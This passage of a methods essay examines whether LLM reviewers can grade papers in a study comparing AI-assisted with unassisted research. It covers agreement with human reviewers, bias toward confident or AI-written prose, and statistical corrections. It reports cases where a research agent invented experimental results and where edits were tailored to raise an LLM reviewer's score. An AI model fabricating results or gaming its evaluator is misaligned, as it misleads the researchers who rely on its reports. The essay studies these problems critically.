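The single-panel method can also set the ceiling too high. If reviewers on a panel influence one another, their shared error looks like agreement about quality. The 2014 data suggest this happens. Cortes and Lawrence's variances imply a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers, which they compare with the 0.55 they observed between committees. But the committees' scores were averages of at least three reviewers, which should have correlated at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, if the reviewers' errors were independent.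 Experts who grade papers for a speedup study should therefore submit their ratings before discussing the papers.

Any claim that a score tracks quality needs this kind of allowance for unreliable human ratings, as *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) also argues. Without it, a reviewer can look worse than it is because the experts' ratings were noisy, or better because the sample was easy.

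### The Automated Reviewer

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper on The AI Scientist, makes the best-known claim that an LLM reviewer matches humans. The AI Scientist writes papers, and its developers needed a cheap way to grade them. Their Automated Reviewer gives OpenAI's o4-mini a paper and the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. The model lists strengths and weaknesses, scores soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and makes a provisional decision. After it has done this five times independently, a model acting as area chair reads the reviews and writes a meta-review with a final decision to accept or reject.

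Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with the real ones at ICLR, using balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts + share of rejected papers that it rejects) / 2

Guessing scores 50%. They also report F1, which combines the share of accepted papers that the reviewer finds with the share of the reviewer's acceptances that are right. The human row is their summary of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

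| | Accepted papers it accepts | Rejected papers it rejects | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% | 0.49 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% | 0.62 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% | 0.67 |

Anyone can reproduce the human row, to within rounding, from the published NeurIPS counts by excluding the 118 withdrawn papers, treating one committee's decisions as correct, and scoring the other committee against them. The "human" in this comparison is therefore a committee, with several reviewers, a reply from the authors and a discussion. The Automated Reviewer meets this standard on balanced accuracy, which is harder than matching a single reviewer.

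The Automated Reviewer's apparent advantage on F1 is mostly an artefact of acceptance rates. F1 rises with the share of papers that the conference accepted, which was about 26% in the NeurIPS data, 35% in the older ICLR sample and 44% in the 2025 sample. A reviewer that accepted every paper would get an F1 of 0.61 on the 2025 sample, well above the human score of 0.49. At the NeurIPS acceptance rate, the Automated Reviewer's F1 would be about 0.54 with its first set of error rates and 0.50 with its second.

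The Automated Reviewer and the human committee had equal balanced accuracy but made opposite errors. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer accepted most of the good papers and about half of the bad ones, while the committee rejected most of the bad papers and about half of the good ones. This is largely a difference in strictness, which would matter to a conference but would affect both arms of a speedup study.

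Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison "is not exact", because the humans and the model judged papers from different conferences, but no other modern experiment offers a human figure. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset Lu and colleagues used contains revised papers that already incorporate reviewers' feedback. If accepted papers were revised more thoroughly than rejected ones, the decision could be easier to guess from the text. Overall, the evidence supports the modest claim that the Automated Reviewer predicts a committee's decision about as well as another committee would.

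### Training-data contamination

An LLM may have seen a published paper, its reviews or the conference's decision during training, and could then reproduce the panel's score from memory. This would break the assumption behind the noise ceiling, because the LLM would reproduce that panel's errors as well as its insight. Any agreement that comes from memory will disappear in a speedup study, because the papers are new.

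The Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy was 69% on papers from years that its training data might include, and 66% on papers from the year after the training cutoff. Lu and colleagues conclude that contamination had at most a minimal effect, but their data can't quite establish this. The margins of error are about 4 and 3 points, so the real drop could be anything from zero to about 8 points, compared with an advantage over guessing of only 19 points. Papers and standards also change between years, regardless of contamination. The 66% is the safer estimate of how the reviewer would do on new work.

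Researchers can avoid the problem by testing on papers newer than the model. They also need to turn off web search, as Fichtl and colleagues did, or the model may look up the reviews.

### Correlation with average ratings

Accept-or-reject decisions lose most of the information in review scores, which a speedup study would use directly. Fichtl and colleagues had three models review 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions, using the same versions that the human reviewers had read. Each paper had about four human reviews.

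| Reviewer | Average score | Correlation with average human score | Accepted papers minus rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 | – | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7.9 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

GPT-5's correlation of 0.62 is respectable, though with only 50 papers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.77. If human reviewers are as reliable as those at ICLR 2025, one reviewer's scores should correlate with the average of several others at about 0.45, so GPT-5 probably tracked the panel at least as well as a typical member would have. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 for GPT-5.4 under its best prompt, partly because they compared each score with a single review, which is noisier than an average of four.

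Llama and Qwen were useless for this task. Llama gave almost every paper an 8, and its average score was slightly higher for rejected papers than for accepted ones. An LLM reviewer may fail even if a different model did well on the same task.

All three models gave much higher scores than the human reviewers did. Inflation that is the same in both arms cancels, but a compressed scale shrinks the difference between them. GPT-5's gap between accepted and rejected papers was little more than half of the human gap of 1.53 points, but it would shrink a real difference between arms by less than that ratio implies, because part of the human gap is luck. The conference based its decisions partly on these same human scores, so papers that got lucky with their reviewers were more likely to be accepted. With a reliability of 0.66, only about 1.0 of the 1.53 points reflects the consensus of experts in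 general, and GPT-5 reproduced most of that.

Changing the prompt to remove score inflation can make the scores worse at ranking papers. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) compares prompts on 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. The prompt that brought the average score closest to the human average included past reviews and an instruction to score lower, but it ranked the papers less well. A harsher prompt may therefore make a comparison between study arms less accurate.

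A score can also separate good papers from bad ones but miss smaller differences. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones in a sample of 300 from ICLR 2026, but warns against inferring that the models captured the finer distinctions in the conference's decisions. AI-assisted and unassisted papers on the same problem may differ much less than typical accepted and rejected papers do.

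### Adding a model to the human panel

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test for *PRAIB*, a benchmark of how LLM reviewers behave. Five models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. The benchmark measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human reviewers had an alpha of 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. GPT-5's were 0.36 and 0.26, which Żurawicki and colleagues describe as matching or slightly exceeding the human baseline.

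Żurawicki and colleagues calculated alpha for the human panel, then added GPT-5 as one more reviewer and calculated it again, so these figures don't directly measure GPT-5's agreement with the humans. With four humans and one model, six of the ten reviewer pairs contain only humans, so the second alpha mostly reflects human agreement. If alpha were a simple average over pairs, GPT-5's own agreement with the ICLR reviewers would be about 0.38. That is a good result, if the 0.02 rise in the panel's alpha is more than noise.

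The same dilution makes weak models look better than they are. Adding DeepSeek-V3 to the ICLR panels lowered alpha to 0.14, which is still positive, but the same rough calculation puts DeepSeek's own agreement with the humans below zero. This is partly because alpha counts a difference in overall score level as disagreement, and DeepSeek gave a very large share of papers an 8. Uniform inflation therefore lowers alpha even though it would cancel out in a comparison between arms, and alpha can't show whether a model's errors differ between arms.

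GPT-5's advantage was also smaller for more recent papers. At NeurIPS, adding GPT-5 raised alpha by 0.036 for 2021 papers and 0.077 for 2022 papers, but changed alpha by no more than 0.005 in any later year. Contamination could explain this, since older papers have had more time to get into training data, but so could changes in the papers or the reviewers.

GPT-5 and o4-mini date from 2025, and newer models may do better. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the average human score than another human reviewer did, but notes that such agreement doesn't rule out systematic linguistic biases.

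### The same score for different reasons

Two reviewers can both give a paper a 5, one because an experiment lacks a control and the other because the paper ignores related work. If the researchers then add the missing references, only the second reviewer's score should rise.

PRAIB has some evidence that a model can score papers more like human reviewers do but raise fewer of the same criticisms. OpenReviewer, a small model trained to write conference reviews, barely changed the human panels' agreement (alphas of 0.32 and 0.22), while a small Qwen model lowered it to 0.22 and 0.17. But Qwen's reviews contained 84% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had listed, compared with 73% for OpenReviewer's. These percentages are approximate because another small language model matched the weaknesses.

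The best study of the criticisms themselves is by Kim and colleagues. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human reviewers and three AI reviewers. They decided whether each criticism was correct and, if it was, rated its significance. If it had any significance, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. GPT-5.2 got the highest rating on all three measures for 60% of its criticisms, against 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Its criticisms were correct less often than that reviewer's (86% against 92%), but its correct criticisms were rated more significant.

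For 83% of the human reviewers' criticisms, at least one of the three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper, but they made the same criticism less than half of the time. Human reviewers also often disagreed about what to criticize. A second human repeated 26% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as a single AI reviewer did.

The human reviews were also incomplete. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. When an LLM reviewer marks a paper down for a real flaw that the panel missed, its agreement with the panel falls even though its judgment was better.

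The study is limited evidence about review scores because it covers published papers in the physical, biological and health sciences, not machine-learning submissions, and did not test how often matching scores were given for different reasons. When two of the scientists judged the same criticism, they gave it the same significance rating only 60% of the time.

If an LLM reviewer and experts give similar scores for different reasons, their agreement may not hold in a speedup study, because AI assistance may change which flaws occur together. Among papers written without AI, careful researchers may tend to include both proper controls and a thorough discussion of related work. An LLM reviewer that scores only the related work will agree with experts who score only the controls. But an AI assistant can fill in the related work in minutes without improving the experiment. The LLM's scores would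 then rise in the AI-assisted arm while the experts' would not, even though the two had agreed on papers written without AI.

### From agreement to a difference between arms

Experts are the accepted judges of research, so an LLM reviewer that agrees with them as well as they agree with each other can reasonably replace them for grading one paper. That level of agreement does not justify replacing them in a speedup study, which compares two arms, because the errors of a panel of experts combine differently from those of a single LLM reviewer.

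Suppose that 30 experts each grade ten papers, and that some overrate the style of assisted papers while others underrate it. Let this preference average zero across experts, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points (an invented figure). Averaged over 30 experts, it shifts the difference between the arms by only about 0.6/√30, or 0.11 points. An LLM reviewer with a preference of 0.6 points is no worse than a typical expert on any one paper, but it grades all 300, so the difference shifts by the full 0.6 points. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar observation about conferences, where variation between reviewers can keep one type of paper from being marked down every time. If experts share a preference, averaging their scores won't remove it, and checking the LLM reviewer against them won't reveal it.

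A correlation does put some limit on differential bias, but the limit is very loose. Take equal numbers of papers from two equally good arms, and let r be the correlation between the review score and the expert consensus. The part of the score that doesn't follow the consensus accounts for 1 − r² of its variance. A bias of d between the arms moves each arm's average d/2 from the middle, which contributes d²/4 to that variance. So, measured in standard deviations of the score,

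d ≤ 2√(1 − r²)

An LLM reviewer as good as a NeurIPS committee has an r of about 0.76, which allows a bias of up to 1.3 standard deviations between the arms. Even an r of 0.95 allows a bias of up to 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for most interventions. These limits are worst cases, and they hold only if the test sample includes papers from both arms. A correlation measured on ordinary conference papers sets no limit on the reviewer's bias for or against AI-assisted papers.

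An LLM judge's scores can correlate closely with human scores and still be far off for one group. *FindLink* (2026), a study of how well language models assess scientific connections, compares an LLM judge's average scores for 12 systems with those of human reviewers. The averages correlate at 0.958, but one system, Hunyuan-7B, received 3.48 out of 5 from the humans and 2.25 from the judge. Noise in the human ratings is unlikely to explain this gap, because the three reviewers agreed almost perfectly. Using the judge's scores to compare Hunyuan-7B with a system it scored accurately would give a difference that is off by 1.23 points.

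The AI Scientist's developers relied on this inference when they used the Automated Reviewer to compare groups of papers, as a speedup study would. They graded papers that The AI Scientist had written with different language models, and found that newer models and larger computing budgets led to higher scores. In its announcement, Sakana AI, the company behind the project, describes the reviewer as "as reliable as human reviewers" for new papers on AI and presents the trend across models as a scaling law.

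The validation doesn't support the trend in scores across models very well. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer's accept-or-reject decisions on human-written papers, but the trend uses numerical scores for machine-written ones. In the experiment on computing budgets, average scores were roughly between 3 and 4 out of 10, which means rejection on the NeurIPS scale. The reviewer's accuracy at separating acceptable papers from unacceptable ones is little evidence that it can rank papers that all deserve rejection. Newer models may also score higher because o4-mini prefers how they write. In the external human check, one of three hand-picked papers sent to a workshop scored high enough for acceptance, which can't confirm a trend across models. Newer models probably do write better papers, but the reviewer's agreement with ICLR decisions doesn't establish how much better.

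An LLM reviewer with mediocre expert agreement can still measure a difference between arms if its errors are the same on average in both and the researchers know how its scale relates to the experts'. However, detecting a small difference takes about 1/r² times as many papers as it would with perfect knowledge of the expert consensus, where r is the correlation between the LLM's scores and that consensus. This is 1.7 times as many papers at an r of 0.76 and 11 times as many at 0.3. At an r of zero, no number of papers is enough. Agreement with experts is therefore a good way to eliminate reviewers such as Llama 4 Scout before using experts' time to test them for differential bias.

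## Does the score favour AI-assisted work?

An LLM reviewer can be far too generous and still compare two arms correctly. When Llama 4 Scout reviewed 50 ICLR papers for Fichtl and colleagues, 47 of its reviews contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", against 44 of 192 human reviews. Such generosity doesn't bias the comparison if it raises scores equally in both arms. But an error that depends on whether the work was AI-assisted remains in the measured difference, where it can't be distinguished from an effect of the AI.

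AI assistance could raise a score in several ways without improving the research. It changes the style of the prose and how certain the claims sound, and it lets a researcher collect criticism and revise many times before submitting. Experiments have examined each of these, but all used conference papers rather than the output of a speedup study.

### Papers written by a model

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test. The researchers took 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics, and extracted their keywords. A research agent built on two DeepSeek models used the same keywords to search the literature, choose an idea, plan an experiment and write a paper in the conference's format. Running the experiments would have taken too long, so the agent predicted the results instead and wrote them up.

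DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed all 200 papers, playing every role in a simulated conference review. Three reviewers scored each paper, simulated authors replied, the reviewers scored it again, and an area chair added a seventh score. The final score was the average of the seven, and a paper needed a 6 to be accepted.

| | Human-written | LLM-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
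| Higher score within a pair on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

If the whole gap is bias, and assisted papers in a speedup study attract the same bias, the study would show a benefit of 0.28 points even if the AI had no effect on quality. That gap is small on a ten-point scale but large relative to the spread of the scores. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the win rates imply a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. With 50 papers in each arm, a gap of that size would be nearly four standard errors from zero.

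Li and colleagues checked whether the LLM-written papers were better. They took the 15 pairs with the widest gaps in score, where the LLM-written papers averaged 6.5 and the human-written ones 5.68. Thirteen annotators, all with at least graduate-level training in computer science, compared the papers without knowing who had written them. Two annotators judged each pair. They preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the LLM-written one 33.3% of the time, and called the rest ties.

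The annotators favoured the human-written paper in 17 judgments and the LLM-written paper in 10, which is too small a sample to show that the human-written papers were better. Even so, this split is hard to reconcile with the LLM reviewer's scores, which favoured the LLM-written paper in every pair. However, the pairs with the widest gaps are also those where the reviewer's errors are most likely to have favoured the LLM-written paper, so they exaggerate its typical error. Three of the annotators were co-authors of the study, and six had never reviewed a paper. But Li and colleagues removed the figures and appendices from the human-written papers to disguise them, which probably made those papers look worse.

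The invented results are a bigger problem than the annotation. An empirical paper with made-up data is worth almost nothing as research, however well it reads. Neither the annotators nor the LLM reviewer could tell that the results were invented, because they had only the text. A speedup study should therefore check separately that the reported experiments took place. Conceptual alignment work is harder to check, because a weak model-written argument has no results to verify.

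A second experiment gives better evidence of bias because it compares versions of the same papers. Li and colleagues had an LLM polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The 0.25-point rise is almost as large as the gap between human-written and LLM-written papers. This suggests that much of that gap could come from wording, although polishing can also make a paper clearer, which some experts would count as quality.

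The LLM-written papers were about 17% shorter and used longer words and a much more varied vocabulary. Among human-written papers, scores fell as the abstract contained more negative words, such as "risk", "failure" and "bias", but among LLM-written papers they rose. Li and colleagues attribute this to framing, since the LLM-written abstracts kept a positive tone however many such words they used. This is only a correlation, but it is worrying for alignment research, which is largely about risks and failures ("misalignment" is on their list of negative words). An unassisted paper that describes a danger bluntly might lose points that an assisted paper on the same danger would keep.

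### Favouritism or leniency towards weak papers

Evidence from real conferences is more reassuring at first sight. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They classified a text as LLM-assisted if its word frequencies suggested that a model had produced more than 15% of it. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

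| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores whether or not the paper was LLM-assisted, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers. Adjusting for subject area did not change this figure. Sharma and colleagues then looked at 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review, and compared the two ratings of each paper. The extra increase for LLM-assisted papers fell to 0.10 points (p = 0.058).

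Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the apparent favouritism to leniency towards weak papers. Among papers that a separate human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, scores in LLM-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in human ones, and the difference shrank to about zero for good papers. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest quality band but 2.2% of the highest, so they benefited most from this leniency, which did not depend on who wrote the paper. When the researchers repeated the comparison of ratings for the same paper within each quality band, they found no significant favouritism.

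This explanation is plausible, but the data can't rule out favouritism large enough to matter. Each band contained between 29 and 173 LLM-assisted papers, so the tests had little power. A regression within the bands still found about 0.5 points of extra leniency towards LLM-assisted papers of middling quality. Among accepted papers the estimate was 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.39, which includes the original 0.38.

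The bands are also a crude control for quality, because a single human rating is noisy. Within the lowest band, human reviewers still rated the LLM-assisted papers about a point below the others, which suggests they were weaker. Leniency towards weak papers would then produce some apparent favouritism towards LLM-assisted work even within a band.

Most of these reviews came from people who used an LLM and could overrule it. To see how a model scores papers alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. GPT-4o rated LLM-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than the human reviewers did, and the other papers 1.62 points higher. Among accepted papers, the difference between these two figures disappeared.

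GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. Suppose humans rated the two groups 4.25 and 4.9 on average (invented numbers). A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would then produce almost the same figures, overrating the weaker group more without responding to anything in the text. GPT-4o had no instruction to be lenient, and it is unclear why it avoided low scores. People who used LLMs for their reviews separated weak papers from strong ones better than GPT-4o did, perhaps because they lowered the model's rating or asked it to be more critical.

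Newer models have a milder form of the problem. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini inflated the ratings of weaker papers but came closer to human ratings on stronger ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, all three models used a narrower part of the scale than humans did on ICLR 2026 papers, and two gave comparatively low ratings to the papers the conference chose for talks.

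Leniency would be harmless in a speedup study if both arms produced equally good work. But the study exists to find out whether they do, so it can't control for quality as Sharma and colleagues did. To a first approximation,

measured difference = b × (true difference in quality) + d

where b is how far the review score rises when quality rises by one point, and d is the favouritism towards assisted papers of equal quality. A compressed scale gives a small b, which hides harm as well as benefit. Take an invented b of 0.3 and suppose that d is the 0.28 points from *LLM-REVal*. If AI assistance lowered quality by 0.93 points, the study would find no difference at all.

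However, compression can't explain the result in *LLM-REVal*, because it brings the scores of weak and strong papers closer together without ranking the weak ones higher. Either the LLM-written papers were better as texts, or the reviewer rewarded something about them that has little to do with quality.

### Confident prose

Confident wording is one possible reason the score might favour AI-assisted work. *Style over Substance?* tested this on 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in several styles, with instructions to keep the claims, evidence, length and structure unchanged. In one pair of versions, the confident one used more words like "clearly" and "demonstrates", and the cautious one used more words like "may" and "suggests". Another pair imitated native and non-native academic English, both without grammatical errors. Six LLM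 reviewers then scored each version separately.

The study checked the content of the rewrites automatically. Between 57% and 80% of sentences were identical to the originals, and the rewrites scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on a measure of factual consistency. The hedged version scored lowest on this measure, partly because hedging itself lowers the score.

Confidence had a clear effect on every reviewer. These are the average scores out of ten:

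| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged | Confident minus hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.31 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 0.78 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, it would have accepted only the confident version for 21% of papers and only the hedged version for 2.8%.

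No reviewer's overall scores differed significantly between the native and non-native English versions. The test was sensitive enough to detect a difference, because when GPT-5.5 was told to give weight to style, it scored the native version higher almost seven times as often as the non-native one. This suggests that fluency has little effect on overall scores without that instruction, at least among papers that are already grammatical.

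The confidence effect is mostly a penalty for hedging. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident version significantly higher than the original, while Claude and Gemini scored it lower. Adding hedges to the confident version lowered scores for all three reviewers tested, but adding confident words to the hedged version lowered them too. The hedged papers had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. The two arms of a speedup study are unlikely to differ that much, so the effect there should be smaller. Which arm it favours would depend on the AI assistant, since some models add caveats and others remove them.

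A hedge is arguably part of a paper's content, since a claim that a method "may" reduce deception is weaker than a claim that it does. A careful expert might therefore also rate the hedged paper lower. The study can't test this because it has human ratings of the originals only. But even if experts agreed with the LLM reviewers, the scores would still be a problem for a speedup study, because the assistant could raise them by overstating the same evidence.

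Claude's close agreement with human reviewers gave no hint of this sensitivity to wording. *Style over Substance?* rescales all scores to run from 0 to 1 and defines agreement as

agreement = 1 − |reviewer's score − average score of the other human reviewers|

Claude's agreement with the human average was 0.882, compared with 0.835 for a human reviewer, 0.811 for GPT-5.5 and 0.791 for Gemini. Even so, Claude's score for a typical paper was about 1.1 points from that average on a ten-point scale. A 0.4-point shift due to wording is well within that error. The measure also favours cautious reviewers, because scores near the middle of the scale are rarely far from an average, while those of a single human with strong opinions often are.

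### Revising to suit the reviewer

An assistant can also criticise a draft and help fix it, as often as the researcher likes. Hatzel and colleagues automated this loop on their 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed a paper, an LLM edited it to address the review, and the cycle repeated ten times. Of the three editing prompts they used, one allowed only cosmetic changes, one neither forbade nor invited deeper changes, and one allowed anything, including fabricated evidence.

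| Edits | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| None (same paper scored again) | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic only | 36% | 22% |
| No explicit limit | 31% | 25% |
| Anything, including fabrication | 36% | 28% |

Run noise alone raised 27% of scores, so the net movement is a better guide than the 36%. After cosmetic editing, the share of papers whose scores rose was 14 percentage points larger than the share whose scores fell. Scores rose by a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and by about a third among papers that the conference had rejected. Allowing the editing model to fabricate results raised scores less than one would expect. The model mostly added methodological detail instead, and Hatzel and colleagues suspect that its safety training limited how much it fabricated or that its additions made the papers inconsistent.

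Hatzel and colleagues leave open whether the edits improved the papers. Most of the edits in the cosmetic setting clarified or reorganised the text, which can make a paper better. But no human reviewed the edited papers, and the model that gave the final score had also provided the criticisms that guided the edits.

*LLM-REVal* partly answers this question with a similar loop. Li and colleagues took 22 LLM-written papers that DeepSeek-R1 had scored below 6 and revised them using its reviews. DeepSeek's average score rose by 0.30 points. Some of the improvement was real, since two of the co-authors judged that the revisions had resolved 81 of the 174 criticisms that rewriting could address. But a general improvement should have raised other models' scores by similar amounts, and when they scored the same originals and revisions, the rise was 0.19 for Qwen3, 0.10 for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini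 2.5 Flash-Lite. Part of DeepSeek's larger rise is probably luck, since the papers were chosen for their low DeepSeek scores, and part probably comes from tailoring the papers to what DeepSeek scores highly.

In a speedup study, only the assisted arm can use LLM feedback to revise its papers. Any resulting rise in score is a legitimate benefit of AI if experts would also find the papers clearer, but it is bias if only the LLM reviewer would. Hiding the reviewer's model and prompt from participants reduces this bias, but an assistant that makes similar criticisms will still steer papers towards a higher score.

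### What the remedies leave in place

One way to correct for a preference about style is to have one model rewrite every paper in the same style before scoring. If LLM polishing raises a human-written paper's score by a quarter of a point, polishing the papers in both arms should remove much of the unfair advantage. An assistant may also lengthen the discussion of related work or make the structure neater, and rewriting sentences would not undo those changes.

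Rewriting also carries risks. The versions in *Style over Substance?* kept more than half of their sentences unchanged, so a model would have to rewrite much more heavily to make the two arms indistinguishable. Heavier rewriting is more likely to change the content, for example by deleting a justified hedge. Rewriting can also move the scores by more than the style difference it is meant to remove. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored all of Claude's rewrites at least half a point below the originals on average. A uniform drop would cancel when the arms are compared, but the drop may not be uniform if one arm's papers need more rewriting. If clearer writing is a real benefit of AI, rewriting also removes that benefit from the result.

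Rewriting may be more useful as a test. The researchers can have an AI assistant polish a sample of the unassisted papers, check that the content is unchanged, and score both versions. The average rise in score estimates how much style alone adds in their study, without requiring expert ratings of quality. The test doesn't capture biases from content or structure.

Hiding the arm from the reviewer has no downside, so a study should always do it. Filenames, acknowledgements and mentions of AI tools could all reveal which papers had assistance. But the biases above appeared without any label. The reviewers in *Style over Substance?* saw anonymised papers, and those in *LLM-REVal* worked from the content alone. An LLM reviewer can give AI-assisted papers higher scores without identifying them, by rewarding features they have more often.

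Choosing a reviewer from a different model family than the assistant should remove a model's preference for its own writing. In *LLM-REVal*, this didn't remove the gap. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on three of the ten topics with reviewers from other companies, while DeepSeek models remained the authors:

| Reviewer | Human-written | LLM-written | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
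| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

The gap was wider when Gemini was the reviewer than when DeepSeek's own model was. Three topics are too few to rank the reviewers, but the result is evidence against self-preference as the main cause. Models from several companies also penalised hedging. Using a reviewer from a different model family than the assistant would therefore leave in place any preference that the families share. It is also difficult to arrange if participants can choose their own assistants.

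The remaining remedy measures the bias instead of preventing it. Experts rate papers from both arms, and the researchers form pairs of one assisted and one unassisted paper with the same expert rating. If the assisted papers get higher review scores on average, the difference estimates d. This estimate includes bias from any source, whether wording, structure or content. However, the method needs many expert ratings. If the difference in score within a pair has a standard deviation of 1 point (an invented figure), 50 pairs give a 95% margin of error of 0.28 points, which is as large as the bias in question. Pairing also discards papers with no equally rated match in the other arm, while a correction based on expert labels from each arm can use all the rated papers.

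Matching on noisy ratings has a less obvious flaw. When a paper gets an unusually high or low rating for its arm, part of the reason is usually luck, so its true quality is probably closer to its arm's average. If R is the reliability of the expert ratings within each arm, then two papers with equal ratings still differ in expected quality by

(1 − R) × (true difference between the arms)

Suppose that AI improves papers by half a point. If the expert ratings have a reliability of 0.66, the assisted paper in a matched pair is still about 0.17 points better on average. With a reliability of 0.33, it is 0.33 points better. The review scores would reflect some of this difference, and the researchers would mistake it for bias and subtract it from a real benefit. Using more experts per paper reduces the error, but it disappears only if the ratings are perfect or the arms are equally good.

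Like any check against experts, matched pairs can't reveal a bias that the experts share with the LLM reviewer. *Style over Substance?* cites an earlier experiment with preliminary evidence that human reviewers give the same abstract a lower rating when its English sounds less native.

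## How should the score be corrected with held-out expert judgments?

To correct the review scores, researchers have experts rate a random sample of papers from both arms. They compare these ratings with the LLM's scores for the same papers to estimate how much the LLM overrates papers in each arm on average, then subtract that amount from the arm's average score. Unlike matching, this method works with noisy ratings because researchers don't select papers by the ratings they received.

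Education researchers have worked out most of the method for trials whose outcome is a text. In *More power to you*, Mozer and Miratrix (2023) consider a trial of a reading programme in which research assistants scored thousands of schoolchildren's essays by hand. They propose hand-scoring only a random sample from each arm, training a model to predict those scores, running it on every essay, and correcting the estimated effect using the model's average error on the hand-scored essays. They show that the trial could have reached the same substantive conclusions with fewer hand-scored essays.

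*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows what can happen without the correction. It had eight LLMs score essays from a trial of the same programme, then repeated the original analysis with their scores in place of the human ones. The scores from gpt-oss-120B correlated best with the human scores (0.73) but gave a modest estimate of the programme's effect. The model could have produced this result by marking down essays from pupils in the programme.

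### Drawing and rating the expert sample

Once all the papers are in, the researchers should draw the sample at random within each arm. A sample of the papers that look most suspicious would overstate the average error, as the widest-gap pairs in *LLM-REVal* probably did.

Random sampling can still be selective in a controlled way. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) proposes dividing each arm's texts into groups, or strata, and sampling some more heavily than others. The standard rule is

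ratings in a stratum ∝ (papers in the stratum) × (standard deviation of the reviewer's error there)

If the LLM reviewer is erratic on papers it scores low, experts should rate a larger share of those papers. The analysis then has to weight each score stratum by its share of all papers in the arm. With only about 20 expert ratings per arm, a study can probably support at most two strata.

Experts should know neither which arm a paper came from nor what score the LLM gave it. Seeing the score would pull their ratings towards it and make the LLM look more accurate than it is. The writing may reveal the arm, so the researchers can ask each expert to guess it after rating a paper, and report how often the guesses were right. The mix of papers from the two arms should also be the same for every expert. Otherwise, a lenient expert who rated mostly assisted papers would distort the correction.

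A fixed number of expert ratings gives a more precise estimate of the average error in review scores if each rating goes to a different paper. Suppose that the difference between a review score and one expert's rating has a variance of 1.0, of which 0.6 is the expert's own noise (invented figures). Rating 40 papers once each estimates the average error with a variance of 1.0/40, or 0.025, while rating 20 papers twice each gives (0.4 + 0.3)/20, or 0.035. Most papers therefore need only one rating. But perhaps a third should get at least two, because without repeated ratings nobody can estimate the noise ceiling or tell a poor LLM reviewer from inconsistent experts.

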